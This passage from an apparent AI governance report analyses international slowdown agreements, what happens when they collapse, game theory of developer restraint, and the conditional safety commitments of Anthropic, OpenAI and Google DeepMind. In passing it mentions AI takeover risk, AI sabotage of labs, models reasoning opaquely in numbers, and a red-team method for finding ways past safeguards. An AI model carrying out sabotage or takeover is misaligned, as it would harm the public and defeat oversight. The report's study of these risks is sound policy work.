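**From mixed to agreement.** The equipment for checking compliance is fairly cheap. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote *AI 2040*, estimates in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add 0.1 to 1 percent to the price of each new data centre. Contacts take longer to build. He compares the contact an agreement would need with that in the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, whose staffs were in constant touch even though the Soviets were spying on the American atomic bomb project.

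The larger loss is a leading company's advantage over its rivals. In *AI 2040*, companies publish their research methods, which lets rivals catch up. Kokotajlo sees this as a benefit because it stops a few companies from controlling the most powerful AI. But if the agreement fails, companies can't take back the methods they have published.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of *AI 2040*'s authors, considers a less drastic version, in which a few auditors work in long-term isolation, see the methods, and pass on only agreed information. It estimates that secret projects could use 38 percent of all AI progress under full publication, compared with 24 percent with isolated auditors. The public and outside experts would get 90 percent of the information that matters for safety decisions under full publication, but only 40 percent from the auditors. The paper still favors full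 publication, because regulators need detailed knowledge to make good rules. A developer that doubts the agreement will last should start with the auditors, since it can publish later if the agreement holds.

**From mixed to go-alone.** A developer can make this change without anyone's consent, so it is easy to make carelessly. The developer has to move staff and computing power to its own safety work, and may be tempted to save money by closing its small diplomatic team and ending its research on inspections. Keeping both costs little and lets the developer return to the mixed plan later. It should avoid releasing the weights of powerful models to win customers from a rival, because no later agreement can recall them.

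**From go-alone to a late agreement.** Kokotajlo now thinks that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. He argues that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing American progress would also slow China's. If he is right, a country that starts by working carefully on its own could later reach an agreement, as long as it keeps enough of a lead to bargain with.

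Waiting makes inspections harder, though. Suppose a secret project becomes dangerous with 100,000 chips. To rule out such a project, inspectors would have to account for 99 percent of the world's chips if there were 10 million, and 99.9 percent if there were 100 million. Better published methods would also reduce the number of chips a secret project needs, so inspectors would have to account for an even larger share.

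### When an agreement collapses

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* cites an *AI 2040* co-author's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50 percent chance of breaking down or seriously degrading in its first ten years. If the risk were the same every year, it would be nearly 7 percent a year, or about 19 percent over the first three years. Anyone who signs such an agreement therefore needs a plan for what to do if it fails.

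The end of an agreement could be worse than never having had one, because countries go on building computing power while they hold back research. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very advanced AI, compares this to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then fills its streets with dry wood. The wood is the computing power, and the fire is an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems speed up AI research, which produces better AI systems, which speed it up further.

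In *AI 2040*, the world's computing power grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040. *AI 2040* estimates that every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the agreement collapsed in 2033, the explosion would therefore be about 25 times faster than in 2030, and if it collapsed in 2040, about 600 times faster. Progress that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Even one year of growth at the 2030 to 2033 rate, which is about fivefold, would make the explosion about three times faster.

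Ideas accumulate too in the scenario, as companies publish new methods and governments then decide which are too dangerous to use. Anyone who breaks the agreement could start using all the banned methods at once. More companies and countries would also have enough chips and knowledge to try. Each would have reason to fear that another was about to cheat, and therefore to cheat first.

A commenter on the forum version of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that more chips can't speed up everything, since researchers may have to wait a week for an experiment's result however much computing power they have. If such waits make up a tenth of a year's work, the work would still take about 37 days even with everything else 600 times faster. That is much longer than a day, but still very little time for a government to respond. A pause also gives people time to learn about alignment, which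 would make a later explosion less dangerous at any given speed. The collapse of an agreement could therefore leave the world better or worse prepared than before.

How much this matters depends on how dangerous the race would have been without an agreement. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives a 95 percent chance of a great future after a well-run ten-year slowdown, 50 percent after a crude one that only caps computing power, and 20 percent with no slowdown. If either slowdown has a 50 percent chance of collapse and, in the worst case, every collapse ends in disaster, the well-run one still gives a 47.5 percent chance of a great future, more than twice the chance with no slowdown. The crude one gives 25 percent, barely an improvement.

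Somebody else might think that things would go well 90 percent of the time with no slowdown. With the same figures as before for a well-run slowdown, they should want one only if the chance of a great future after a collapse is above 85 percent. Forethought's warning therefore matters most to people who are fairly optimistic about AI, because those who expect disaster anyway have little more to lose if it comes sooner.

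#### Returning to the starting point

*AI 2040* addresses this problem by putting each country's new data centres within its rival's reach, so they can be destroyed if the agreement ends. Each country's chips also need regular coded messages from the other to keep working. Ideally, each owner would wreck its own equipment before the other side could seize it, so nobody would have to bomb anything. If the data centres were far from the rival, the two countries might fight over them, or neither might bother to destroy them.

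Both sides would also keep an agreed reserve of chips, called "cold storage", in proportion to what they had before the deal. In principle, if the deal collapsed, they would then return to where they began.

Forethought doubts that this would work. Inspectors might need several days to detect cheating, by which time an explosion could be over, or the cheating side could have copied its model weights to a safe place. It might also have disabled the shutdown mechanism or sent troops to defend its data centres. A third power would complicate matters further because China and Europe, for example, might cheat together in a way that the United States couldn't stop.

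Forethought worries most that the injured country would choose not to act. Nuclear deterrence keeps the peace because neither side wants to start the destruction, but here the same reluctance would protect the cheat. To stop the cheat from rebuilding quickly, the injured country would also have to destroy its chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. The injured country would lose its own factories and robots in return.

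The reserve makes this worse for China. By 2040 in the scenario, China has 20 percent of the world's computing power and the United States has 35 percent. The reserve is split 8 to 80 in the United States' favor. If China caught the United States cheating and both lost everything outside the reserve, China would go from having more than half as much computing power as its rival to a tenth as much. It would be no worse off than before the agreement, but much worse off than if it had ignored the cheating and joined the race. A more equal reserve would give China a better reason to enforce the deal, but would leave the United States relatively weaker than when it signed.

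Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems destroy the data centres automatically when they detect a violation. That would remove the hesitation, but a false alarm could ruin much of the world economy. It would also give AI control of weapons, even though the agreement exists because people don't yet know how to make AI trustworthy.

It is also unclear who would decide that the agreement had ended. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the AI Futures Project explains how countries would track and destroy chips but gives the deal no actual decision procedures. An agreement that weakens slowly, through late inspections and disputed exceptions, may never produce a violation clear enough to justify destroying chips.

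#### Less to destroy

Forethought proposes instead to limit chip production and let AI improve slowly through better methods, which would leave less computing power to destroy. By the estimate used above, if the world's stock of chips only doubled during the agreement, a renewed race would be about 1.6 times faster, rather than 25 or 600 times.

Much of Forethought's argument is about which route is easier to reverse. Countries that start by improving methods can add chips later if they need them, although construction takes time. If they start by building chips instead, they would have to destroy valuable property to change course. Since nobody yet knows whether inspections and rapid shutdown will work, Forethought would begin by improving methods.

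The *AI 2040* team sees more danger in ideas than in extra chips, because nobody can take ideas back once they leak. Extra chips also have a safety benefit, since developers can use them to run large models that reason in readable text instead of more efficient ones that reason in numbers people can't follow. Forethought accepts both points but isn't sure which route is safer overall.

The disagreement is partly about what "irreversible" means. A published method can't be erased, and governments may never be willing to destroy chips even though they physically can. *AI 2040* calls for both publishing methods and building chips, so it has both problems. An agreement that limited new chips and kept dangerous methods among isolated auditors would leave fewer chips and less public knowledge of those methods if it failed. But it would also slow progress on alignment and give more power to the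 few people who saw the methods.

No design fully returns the parties to their starting point, but some come closer than others. Countries could add data centres only as fast as inspectors showed they could monitor them. They could also stock the reserve with something that helps both sides after a collapse. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* suggests chips with a safer model permanently built in that could run nothing else. Alignment research the parties had shared would also survive.

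A single company can't arrange any of this, but it can prepare for the agreement to collapse. It should keep its safety team together during the agreement, reserve computing power for that team, and decide in advance what it would stop or start in the first week after a collapse. If it disbanded the team because the agreement seemed secure, it couldn't carry out the go-alone plan when it needed to.

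### Spending a lead early or late

A company that acts alone has to decide when to use its lead. The alignment roadmap that accompanies *AI 2040* covers a responsible company that is one to twelve months ahead. By default, the company keeps improving its AI under close supervision until the AI is capable enough to take over safety research. It then stops and uses most of its lead to make that AI trustworthy. It saves the rest because the AI will also need time to make its successors safe.

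The case for waiting is that better AI gets more research done in each month of the pause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that today's systems make safety research three times faster and next year's will make it ten times faster. A six-month pause would produce 18 months' worth of research now or 60 months' worth next year. But the company has to keep control of increasingly capable systems until then, and following the roadmap means accepting some risk that it will fail to.

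Several conditions would change the timing:

- If the lead is large, the company can afford an early pause as well as a late one.
- If its methods of control are likely to fail before the AI is good enough at safety research, there is a case for stopping sooner, though the company would get less help from its AI.
- If foreign rivals advance mainly by copying the company's work, slowing down early costs it little, because they slow down too.

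The most drastic option is for the company to stop improving its AI, let a rival overtake it, and put everything into safety research that the new leader could use. Like a country's decision to pause alone, this would be a sacrifice that shows good faith. It would also be very hard to reverse, and the new leader might ignore the research. The roadmap expresses doubt that many chief executives would agree to it.

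They also say that an AI takeover is arguably the most likely outcome even if a company follows their advice, because a few months is too little time to make AI safe with any confidence. So they recommend that the company use its AI to improve inspection technology and show governments the dangers while it still has a lead, which could make a late agreement possible.

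## Writing commitments that depend on what others do

A developer's safety policy can affect the conditions it has to plan for, because rivals read it and may change their own plans in response. Developers can try to use this influence by making a *conditional commitment*, a promise whose content depends on a stated condition, such as what competitors do. Such a commitment can give rivals a reason to hold back, but if it is carelessly worded, it can give them an excuse to wait for somebody else to go first.

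### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers must each decide whether to hold back a dangerous model or race to release it, and neither knows what the other will choose. The table shows invented payoffs for one developer, and the other's are the same.

| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Both developers do best if both hold back, but one that holds back alone gets nothing, so each needs some confidence in the other. If *q* is the probability that the other holds back, holding back is worth 4*q* and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*. Holding back is therefore better when *q* is above two-thirds. If each developer thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the other will hold back, both will race, even though both would have preferred not to, and each will then think its suspicion was justified.

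Early detection helps, even if it can't prevent cheating. Suppose a developer would quickly find out that its rival was racing and could make up some of the lost ground, raising the payoff from holding back alone from 0 to 1. Holding back is then worth 1 + 3*q* and is the better choice when *q* is above one-half.

The game becomes a *prisoner's dilemma* if racing past a restrained rival yields more than joint restraint does. If it yields 5 instead of 3, racing is worth 2 + 3*q*, which is more than the 4*q* from restraint for every possible value of *q*. In a single round, each developer therefore does better by racing, however confident it is that the other will show restraint, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 4.

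Holding back can still be the better choice if the developers face the same decision repeatedly. Suppose each holds back until the other races, and after that both race permanently. A developer that cheats gains 1 point now and loses 2 points in every later round, so holding back is better if the chance of another round is always above one-third. If cheating takes two rounds to notice, the chance has to be above 58 percent. If the first developer to race could gain an irreversible lead, there would be no later rounds in which to punish that developer. People who expect AI progress to become very fast therefore have less reason to rely on repetition to sustain restraint.

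The more rivals there are, the harder it is to be confident that all of them will hold back. If each of four rivals has an independent 90 percent chance of holding back, the chance that all four do is 66 percent.

In the original game, a believable promise to hold back whatever happens is enough to get the rival to hold back, because the rival then gets 4 by holding back and only 3 by racing. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same promise gives the rival a reason to race, because racing then gets it 5 instead of 4. A promise to hold back only if the rival does works in both games, because the rival then gets 4 by holding back and 2 by racing. But the developer has to see what the rival is doing in time to respond, and if both promise only to follow, neither has a reason to hold back first.

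### When nobody knows where the danger begins

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg report the kind of climate experiment that Mengesha applies to AI. They put people in groups of ten and let each player buy up to 20 chips for a common fund. Ten of a player's chips cost €0.10 each and the other ten cost €1 each. Every chip in the fund paid every player €0.05. If the fund fell short of a threshold, each player lost €15. Players could propose a target and pledge an amount beforehand, but neither was binding.

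Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips. If everyone gives 15, a player who withholds one chip saves €1 and loses €15, so nobody has a reason to cheat. Other groups knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200. Within that range, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by 1 percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the player who buys it. The player also gets €0.05 from the fund, but the chip costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the group as a whole, so the group would do best to buy all 200, but each player does best by not buying the expensive ones. Uncertainty about the threshold therefore turns a game in which players only need confidence in one another into a prisoner's dilemma.

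The players behaved much as this arithmetic predicts. Most groups that knew the threshold reached it, even when they were unsure how large the loss would be. Groups that didn't know the threshold gave fewer than 100 chips on average, too few to avert the disaster even at the lowest possible threshold.

In a second experiment, published in 2014, Barrett and Dannenberg narrowed the range and found that behaviour changed sharply at a dividing line. With the payoffs above, the line falls at a range of about 16 chips, because an extra chip is worth more than €1 to its buyer only when the range is narrower than that. Research that narrowed the range from 100 chips to 40 would be scientific progress but might not change anyone's behaviour.

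AI developers are probably on the wrong side of such a line. Holden Karnofsky, who works on safety policy at Anthropic, reports that the company strengthened its safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show that its models were too weak to help amateurs make biological weapons. More than nine months later, after a large controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky concludes that it was a mistake to expect a single line that companies would recognize when they crossed it.

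Governments can avoid this problem by agreeing on a threshold themselves. If Barrett and Dannenberg's players could have agreed to fine everyone €15 whenever the fund held fewer than 200 chips, a player who withheld one chip would again have saved €1 and lost €15, wherever the real threshold lay. A limit on the computing power used in training works in the same way, because everyone knows what the limit is, even though it may be set in the wrong place.

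### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic made the best-known attempt to write a conditional commitment on AI safety. In September 2023, it became the first company to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

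Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, replaced that commitment. Anthropic cited a collective action problem, arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

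The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept that structure in the latest version, 3.4, which took effect on July 8:

| What the AI can do | What Anthropic plans regardless of others | What it recommends for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep safeguards at least as strong as the present ones | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
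| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend those safeguards to more uses and advise policymakers on the likeliest threats | The same argument for well-funded groups, probably with security against attacks by states |
| Carry out sabotage in places that rely heavily on it, such as AI companies | Report on its models' abilities and behaviour, its monitoring and the overall risk | A strong argument that AI systems won't carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
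| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Log and analyse all critical development work, test alignment systematically, pursue ambitious security research and publish externally reviewed reports | A strong argument that covers leading states, company insiders up to the chief executive, and the AI itself |

Coordination could make the recommended security easier to achieve. Under Anthropic's recommendations, companies bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their model weights, though they would still have to guard against everyone outside the regime.

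Anthropic has also made promises about how it decides whether to go ahead. It publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If it believes the industry as a whole is imposing a high risk, and justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its own models add little to that risk, it must compare its safeguards with competitors' and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

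Anthropic's public roadmap sets goals that the company calls ambitious but achievable, and does not treat as hard commitments. According to *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic met one of these goals in October 2026, nearly three months early. The goal was to build an internal method that finds ways past its safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined.

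### The three scenarios in Appendix A

The commitments that depend on competitors are in an appendix, where Anthropic calls them "necessarily high-level and limited". They cover three scenarios, two of which involve "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automating AI research.

The scenario called *Anthropic in the lead* applies if Anthropic has built or is about to build such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. This is close to Greenblatt's Plan C, in which a company spends its lead on safety. But Anthropic doesn't specify how many months count as significant. The developer in this report's opening example, which was four months ahead and wanted six months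 for safety work, couldn't tell from this wording whether it had to wait.

The scenario *Competitors have strong safety measures* applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic will then match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, as far as it can judge, and delay until it does. If even one of these competitors is careless, the commitment no longer binds Anthropic. In the two-developer game, the commitment is a promise to hold back if the other developer does.

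*General upleveling* applies when a competitor has adopted a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will then make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay anything. This commitment is the easiest to apply today because it doesn't depend on how capable the models are.

No scenario in the appendix covers the case in which Anthropic's rivals are close behind and at least one of them is careless. That is roughly what weak coordination means, so the appendix contains no commitment to delay at the level of coordination where restraint is hardest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover, and Anthropic (2026) added wording in April to make clear that it remains free to do so. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*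 that the company paused the general release of new frontier models in November. A company can therefore hold back without having promised to, but a rival deciding in the summer whether to hold back too could not have counted on Anthropic's pause.

The two scenarios about highly capable models may soon matter. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 10 stock-market filing in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold for automated research, based on what it expected from future models. Anthropic was still working out the implications. For either scenario to apply, Anthropic would also need good evidence about its competitors.

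### A promise that companies can outgrow

Critics see the new policy as a retreat from a promise to pause. Some of them had chosen jobs or defended the company because of that promise, and they object that a company hasn't committed to something if it can rewrite the commitment whenever it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic's board can change the policy after consulting the trust, and did so four times in the five months after version 3.0, though mostly in small ways.

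The old promise was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund point out that a footnote contained an escape clause. In the 2023 version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent measures. All the commitments were therefore conditional in principle, but Anthropic did little to correct the impression that they were binding.

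The larger change is to the default safeguards, which used to be strict, though Anthropic could lower them if competitors were careless. They are now more modest, and Anthropic will adopt stricter ones if competitors are careful or it has a clear lead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20 percent chance of clear evidence that competitors are careful, a 20 percent chance of clear evidence that they are careless, and a 60 percent chance that nobody can tell. Ignoring the case of a clear lead, the strict safeguards apply 80 percent of the time under the old rule and 20 percent under the new one.

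In the two-developer game, that would take a rival's confidence in Anthropic from well above two-thirds to well below it. But this assumes that the rival believed the old promise. If it gave Anthropic only a 25 percent chance of keeping its word when doing so became expensive, its confidence was 0.8 × 0.25, or 20 percent, all along. How serious the retreat is therefore depends largely on how believable the promise was. Williams and Freund already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, which is one reason they worry less about the change than other critics do.

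Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, makes a similar argument. He says such policies were meant to push companies to improve their safeguards, to try out practices that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He denies that a voluntary pause was ever a main goal. In his view, the old policy had begun to work against those aims. It would have required Anthropic to protect its models against theft by the best-resourced states at capability levels that its leaders thought they might reach within two years. He saw no way to achieve that in time without a pause or something close to one, perhaps for several years. The company therefore had a reason to avoid concluding that its models had reached those levels.

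Karnofsky also thinks that a pause by Anthropic alone would do little good in present conditions. Some companies not far behind would see it as an opportunity, so the original game, in which everyone prefers joint restraint, doesn't describe them. For such a company, racing past a restrained leader is worth 5 or more. He doesn't rule out a pause in other circumstances, but he doubts that anyone can specify those circumstances in advance. He regards the scenarios in Appendix A mostly as a signal of Anthropic's intentions.

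Karnofsky works for Anthropic, the company he is defending, but part of his case doesn't depend on trusting him. Other companies' work is hard to observe, so a promise triggered by small changes in it could force Anthropic into an expensive delay for no good reason. But this supports better inspection as much as weaker promises. His argument about incentives is also sound, but it applies to the new policy too. If Anthropic would have to delay after concluding that it is in the lead, it has a reason to conclude that it isn't.

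#### Who decides whether the condition applies

Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable, whether it has a significant lead, and whether its competitors' arguments are strong. Williams and Freund say that under the new transparency measures the company is "grading its own homework", because it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to leave out of the public reports.

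Such judgements can be close. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 estimated that its research had sped up by less than the factor of two that the threshold requires. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But after seeing the private version of Anthropic's report, METR thought those models had plausibly crossed the threshold already. Zinner gives METR's estimate as a factor of 1.97, and notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold.

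METR could publish its disagreement, which is a real check, but it couldn't decide the matter. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that readers can't judge it. A stronger version of Appendix A would let an outside body rule on whether the conditions had been met. That body could look at several companies' confidential evidence, which would also help with Karnofsky's complaint that Anthropic can't see what its competitors are doing.

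#### A verdict from the Centre for the Governance of AI

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund wrote their assessment for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, but the views are their own. Their first reaction to version 3.0 was rather negative, but they came to see it more favorably as they studied it. As they see it, Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it formally but use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. The escape clause would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot, so they prefer an honest change. They also note that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards.

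They still object that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that admitting in a report that risks are high won't alarm people the way a pause would. They also worry that other companies may cite the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing more in return. And they argue that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should be pressing harder for regulation.

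Their most useful suggestion is that Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises. It could have guaranteed minimum staffing or funding for its roadmap goals, or required board approval to release any model above a certain capability. Neither would set it back much in a race. A developer writing its own policy should look for such promises first and attach conditions only to those that would set it back too far if it alone kept them.

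### Competitor clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises first to confirm that the risks really have changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, to check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the competitor's. Critics objected to the clause at the time, according to Fortune (2025).

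The clause may not last, because Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. But in September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still referred readers to the 2025 announcement when it classified its new model, Astra, as a critical cybersecurity risk.

In the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind recommends some safeguards for the whole industry because it believes they protect society much less if only some companies adopt them. The company adds that its own adoption of the framework may depend on whether others adopt similar protocols.

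| Policy | How competitors affect it | If nobody can tell what competitors are doing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | It may lower its safeguards if a competitor passes a danger threshold without equivalent ones | Strict safeguards stay |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | It will add safeguards or delay if it has a clear lead or all close competitors are careful | Present safeguards stay, and stricter ones are optional |
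| OpenAI, 2025 | It may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Existing requirements stay |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Its adoption of the framework may depend on others | Unclear |

OpenAI's clause is better designed than Google DeepMind's because it keeps the stricter default and requires a public announcement. Its weakness is that the last condition is relative. Suppose three companies have safeguards worth 9 out of 10, and a newcomer releases a dangerous system with safeguards worth 3. All three could drop to 4 and still be more protective than the newcomer. If the newcomer then dropped to 1, they could drop to 2. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but each company would judge for itself whether it met that condition, and each could argue that its own change made little difference. A fixed minimum, like Anthropic's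 promise to keep at least its present safeguards against weapons, holds whatever the newcomer does.

### Making the promise together

A company that writes a conditional commitment alone has to guess what its rivals will do. If several companies adopt the same commitment, each can at least see what the others have agreed to.

#### If-then commitments

Karnofsky described the simplest form of conditional commitment in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has a certain dangerous capability, its developer must have certain safeguards in place or delay until it does. The condition concerns the model's capabilities rather than competitors' behavior. People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can sign the same commitment, because anyone who thinks the capability is far off expects to give up little.

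Sixteen companies made a joint promise of this type at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. But each company chose its own thresholds, so the same promise could mean very different things for different companies.

If-then commitments usually need an escape clause in case others ignore them. In 2023, METR suggested that a company invoking the clause should have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that it was doing so and that its own work was no longer safe. Few chief executives would want to send that message, so they would be less likely to use the clause as an excuse but could still invoke it in an emergency.

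OpenAI has since proposed thresholds that companies would share. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes the plan, published around the start of December, under which developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each of a series of limits. The first check would be on how well people can monitor a model. Like Anthropic, OpenAI argues that a company holding back alone can lose ground to competitors. The proposal doesn't specify where the first limit would be or how a company would pass the check, which are the details companies would find hardest to agree on.

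#### Coordinated pausing

In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett extend the if-then form so that one developer's discovery triggers commitments by the others. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain work and notifies the others, who pause related work. They all resume only after they have studied the danger and put agreed precautions in place.

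The developer that finds the problem no longer has to hold back alone, so it avoids the payoff of 0 that makes restraint risky. The companies would also benefit from one another's tests. If four similar models share a dangerous capability and each developer's tests have an independent 50 percent chance of finding it, there is a 94 percent chance that at least one developer will find it.

But a company might test less thoroughly if a bad result would stop the whole industry, including itself. The leading company would also lose most from a pause, while one that was behind might welcome it. Alaga and Schuett consider organizing the scheme through public pressure on each company, a contract among developers, a shared auditor or a legal requirement. Competition law is an obstacle to the contract, because an agreement among rivals to stop work can look like a cartel. A legal requirement avoids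 that problem and covers companies that would never have volunteered, but it applies only in countries that pass the law.

#### A conditional treaty

Governments can make similar promises to each other. In *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten propose a conditional AI safety treaty. Development above an agreed amount of computing power would require audits of the models and of the developer's security and management. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee development and could order a pause if the risks were unacceptable.

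Suppose a government values a pause at −20 and thinks there is only a 5 percent chance that AI will become dangerous enough to require one. For that government, the conditional treaty has an expected value of −1, compared with −20 for an immediate pause. A government that took the danger more seriously would expect to pause sooner but also to gain more from pausing, so both governments might sign the treaty.

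Everyone can know a computing-power threshold in advance, which Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments suggest is important, but they can't know in advance which risks will be judged "unacceptable". A government that had signed because it expected never to pause would have a strong reason to dispute the auditors' findings if they called for a pause. The treaty would be more likely to hold if the parties agreed beforehand on some test results that would require a pause and left the institutes to judge only the remaining cases.

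Many treaties also solve the problem of who goes first by binding nobody until a stated number of countries have joined. In the two-developer game, a country that signs such a treaty gets 4 if the other country signs too and 2 if it doesn't, so it never ends up holding back alone. The Paris climate agreement needed 55 parties responsible for 55 percent of emissions, and it took effect within a year. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 still isn't in force because it needs 44 named countries to ratify it, including the United States and China, and several of the 44 haven't. An AI treaty would achieve little without both the United States and China, but it would be unwise to give 42 other countries a veto as well.

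### Whether planning for a race brings one about

A developer that publishes a go-alone plan, or a policy like Anthropic's, tells its rivals that it doubts they will hold back. Its rivals may conclude that the developer is about to race and decide to race first.

Whether this happens depends partly on how confident the rivals were. If a rival puts the chance of the developer's restraint at 70 percent and the announcement lowers it to 60, the rival crosses the two-thirds threshold and switches from holding back to racing. A rival whose confidence falls from 30 percent to 20 would have raced anyway. *AI 2040* puts the chance of a verified deal with China at 3 to 15 percent, so an open plan for weak coordination probably does little immediate harm between the US and China. Companies in the same country may be closer to the threshold and should be more careful. Even between rivals far from the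 threshold, though, many small losses of confidence could further delay an agreement.

It also matters what the developer is preparing to do:

- Better security and earlier detection of cheating raise the payoff of holding back alone. When that payoff rises from 0 to 1, the confidence a developer needs falls from two-thirds to one-half. This kind of preparation for weak coordination makes restraint more likely.
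- Stockpiling chips for a sudden sprint raises the payoff of racing past a restrained rival. If it rises from 3 to 5, restraint no longer makes sense in a single round.
- Defending society against dangerous AI makes a race less harmful for everyone. If the payoff when both race rises from 2 to 2.5, the confidence a developer needs goes up from 67 to 71 percent. This is a small drawback, and a poor reason to leave people undefended.

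Keeping the plan secret wouldn't avoid the problem, because large companies leak, and a hidden plan to race looks much more like an intention to cheat than a published one does.

Company policies don't show how much these signals matter. Anthropic broadened its escape clause in October 2024, Google DeepMind made adoption of its framework depend on others in February 2025, and OpenAI added its clause that April. Companies may have been copying one another, as people who fear a slide in standards would expect, or responding separately to the same competition. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite came after these changes, so it didn't start the trend.

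A company can also influence what its rivals do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how Anthropic, which he heads, tries to start a "Race to the Top". When a recruit joins because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Amodei is an interested party, and his account concerns practices that rivals can adopt without giving up much, so it is weaker evidence that a company could get others to join it in a long delay. In the same essay, he calls a pause infeasible and undesirable but argues for slowing down, so a rival that wanted to join a slowdown would need to know how much restraint to expect from Anthropic and for how long.

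In its plan, a developer can state what it will do if its rivals race, but also what they would have to show, and to whom, for it to hold back, and how long it would wait for them to hold back too. If the plan leaves out these conditions, rivals learn to expect a race but not how to avoid it.

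## Choosing signposts of rising or falling coordination

If a developer has promised to hold back when its rivals do, it needs a way to tell whether they are holding back. It can't measure their intentions directly, so it has to judge them from what companies and governments say, sign, pay for and give up.

### What to look for

A good signpost is observable, timely and hard to fake, and it is much likelier in one future than in another.

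Whether a signpost is observable depends on the observer. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the US Commerce Department test early versions of their models before release, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Outsiders can see that the agreement exists, but they would learn more from knowing whether a test had ever delayed a release. In September 2026, policy advocates asked President Trump to publish the government's confidential framework for reviewing frontier models. Their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) is mainly about accountability, but secrecy also prevents outsiders, including the Chinese government, from using the framework as a signpost.

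A signpost is timely if it changes early enough for the planner to act. Treaty ratification is good evidence of coordination, but it could come years after a developer has to choose its plan.

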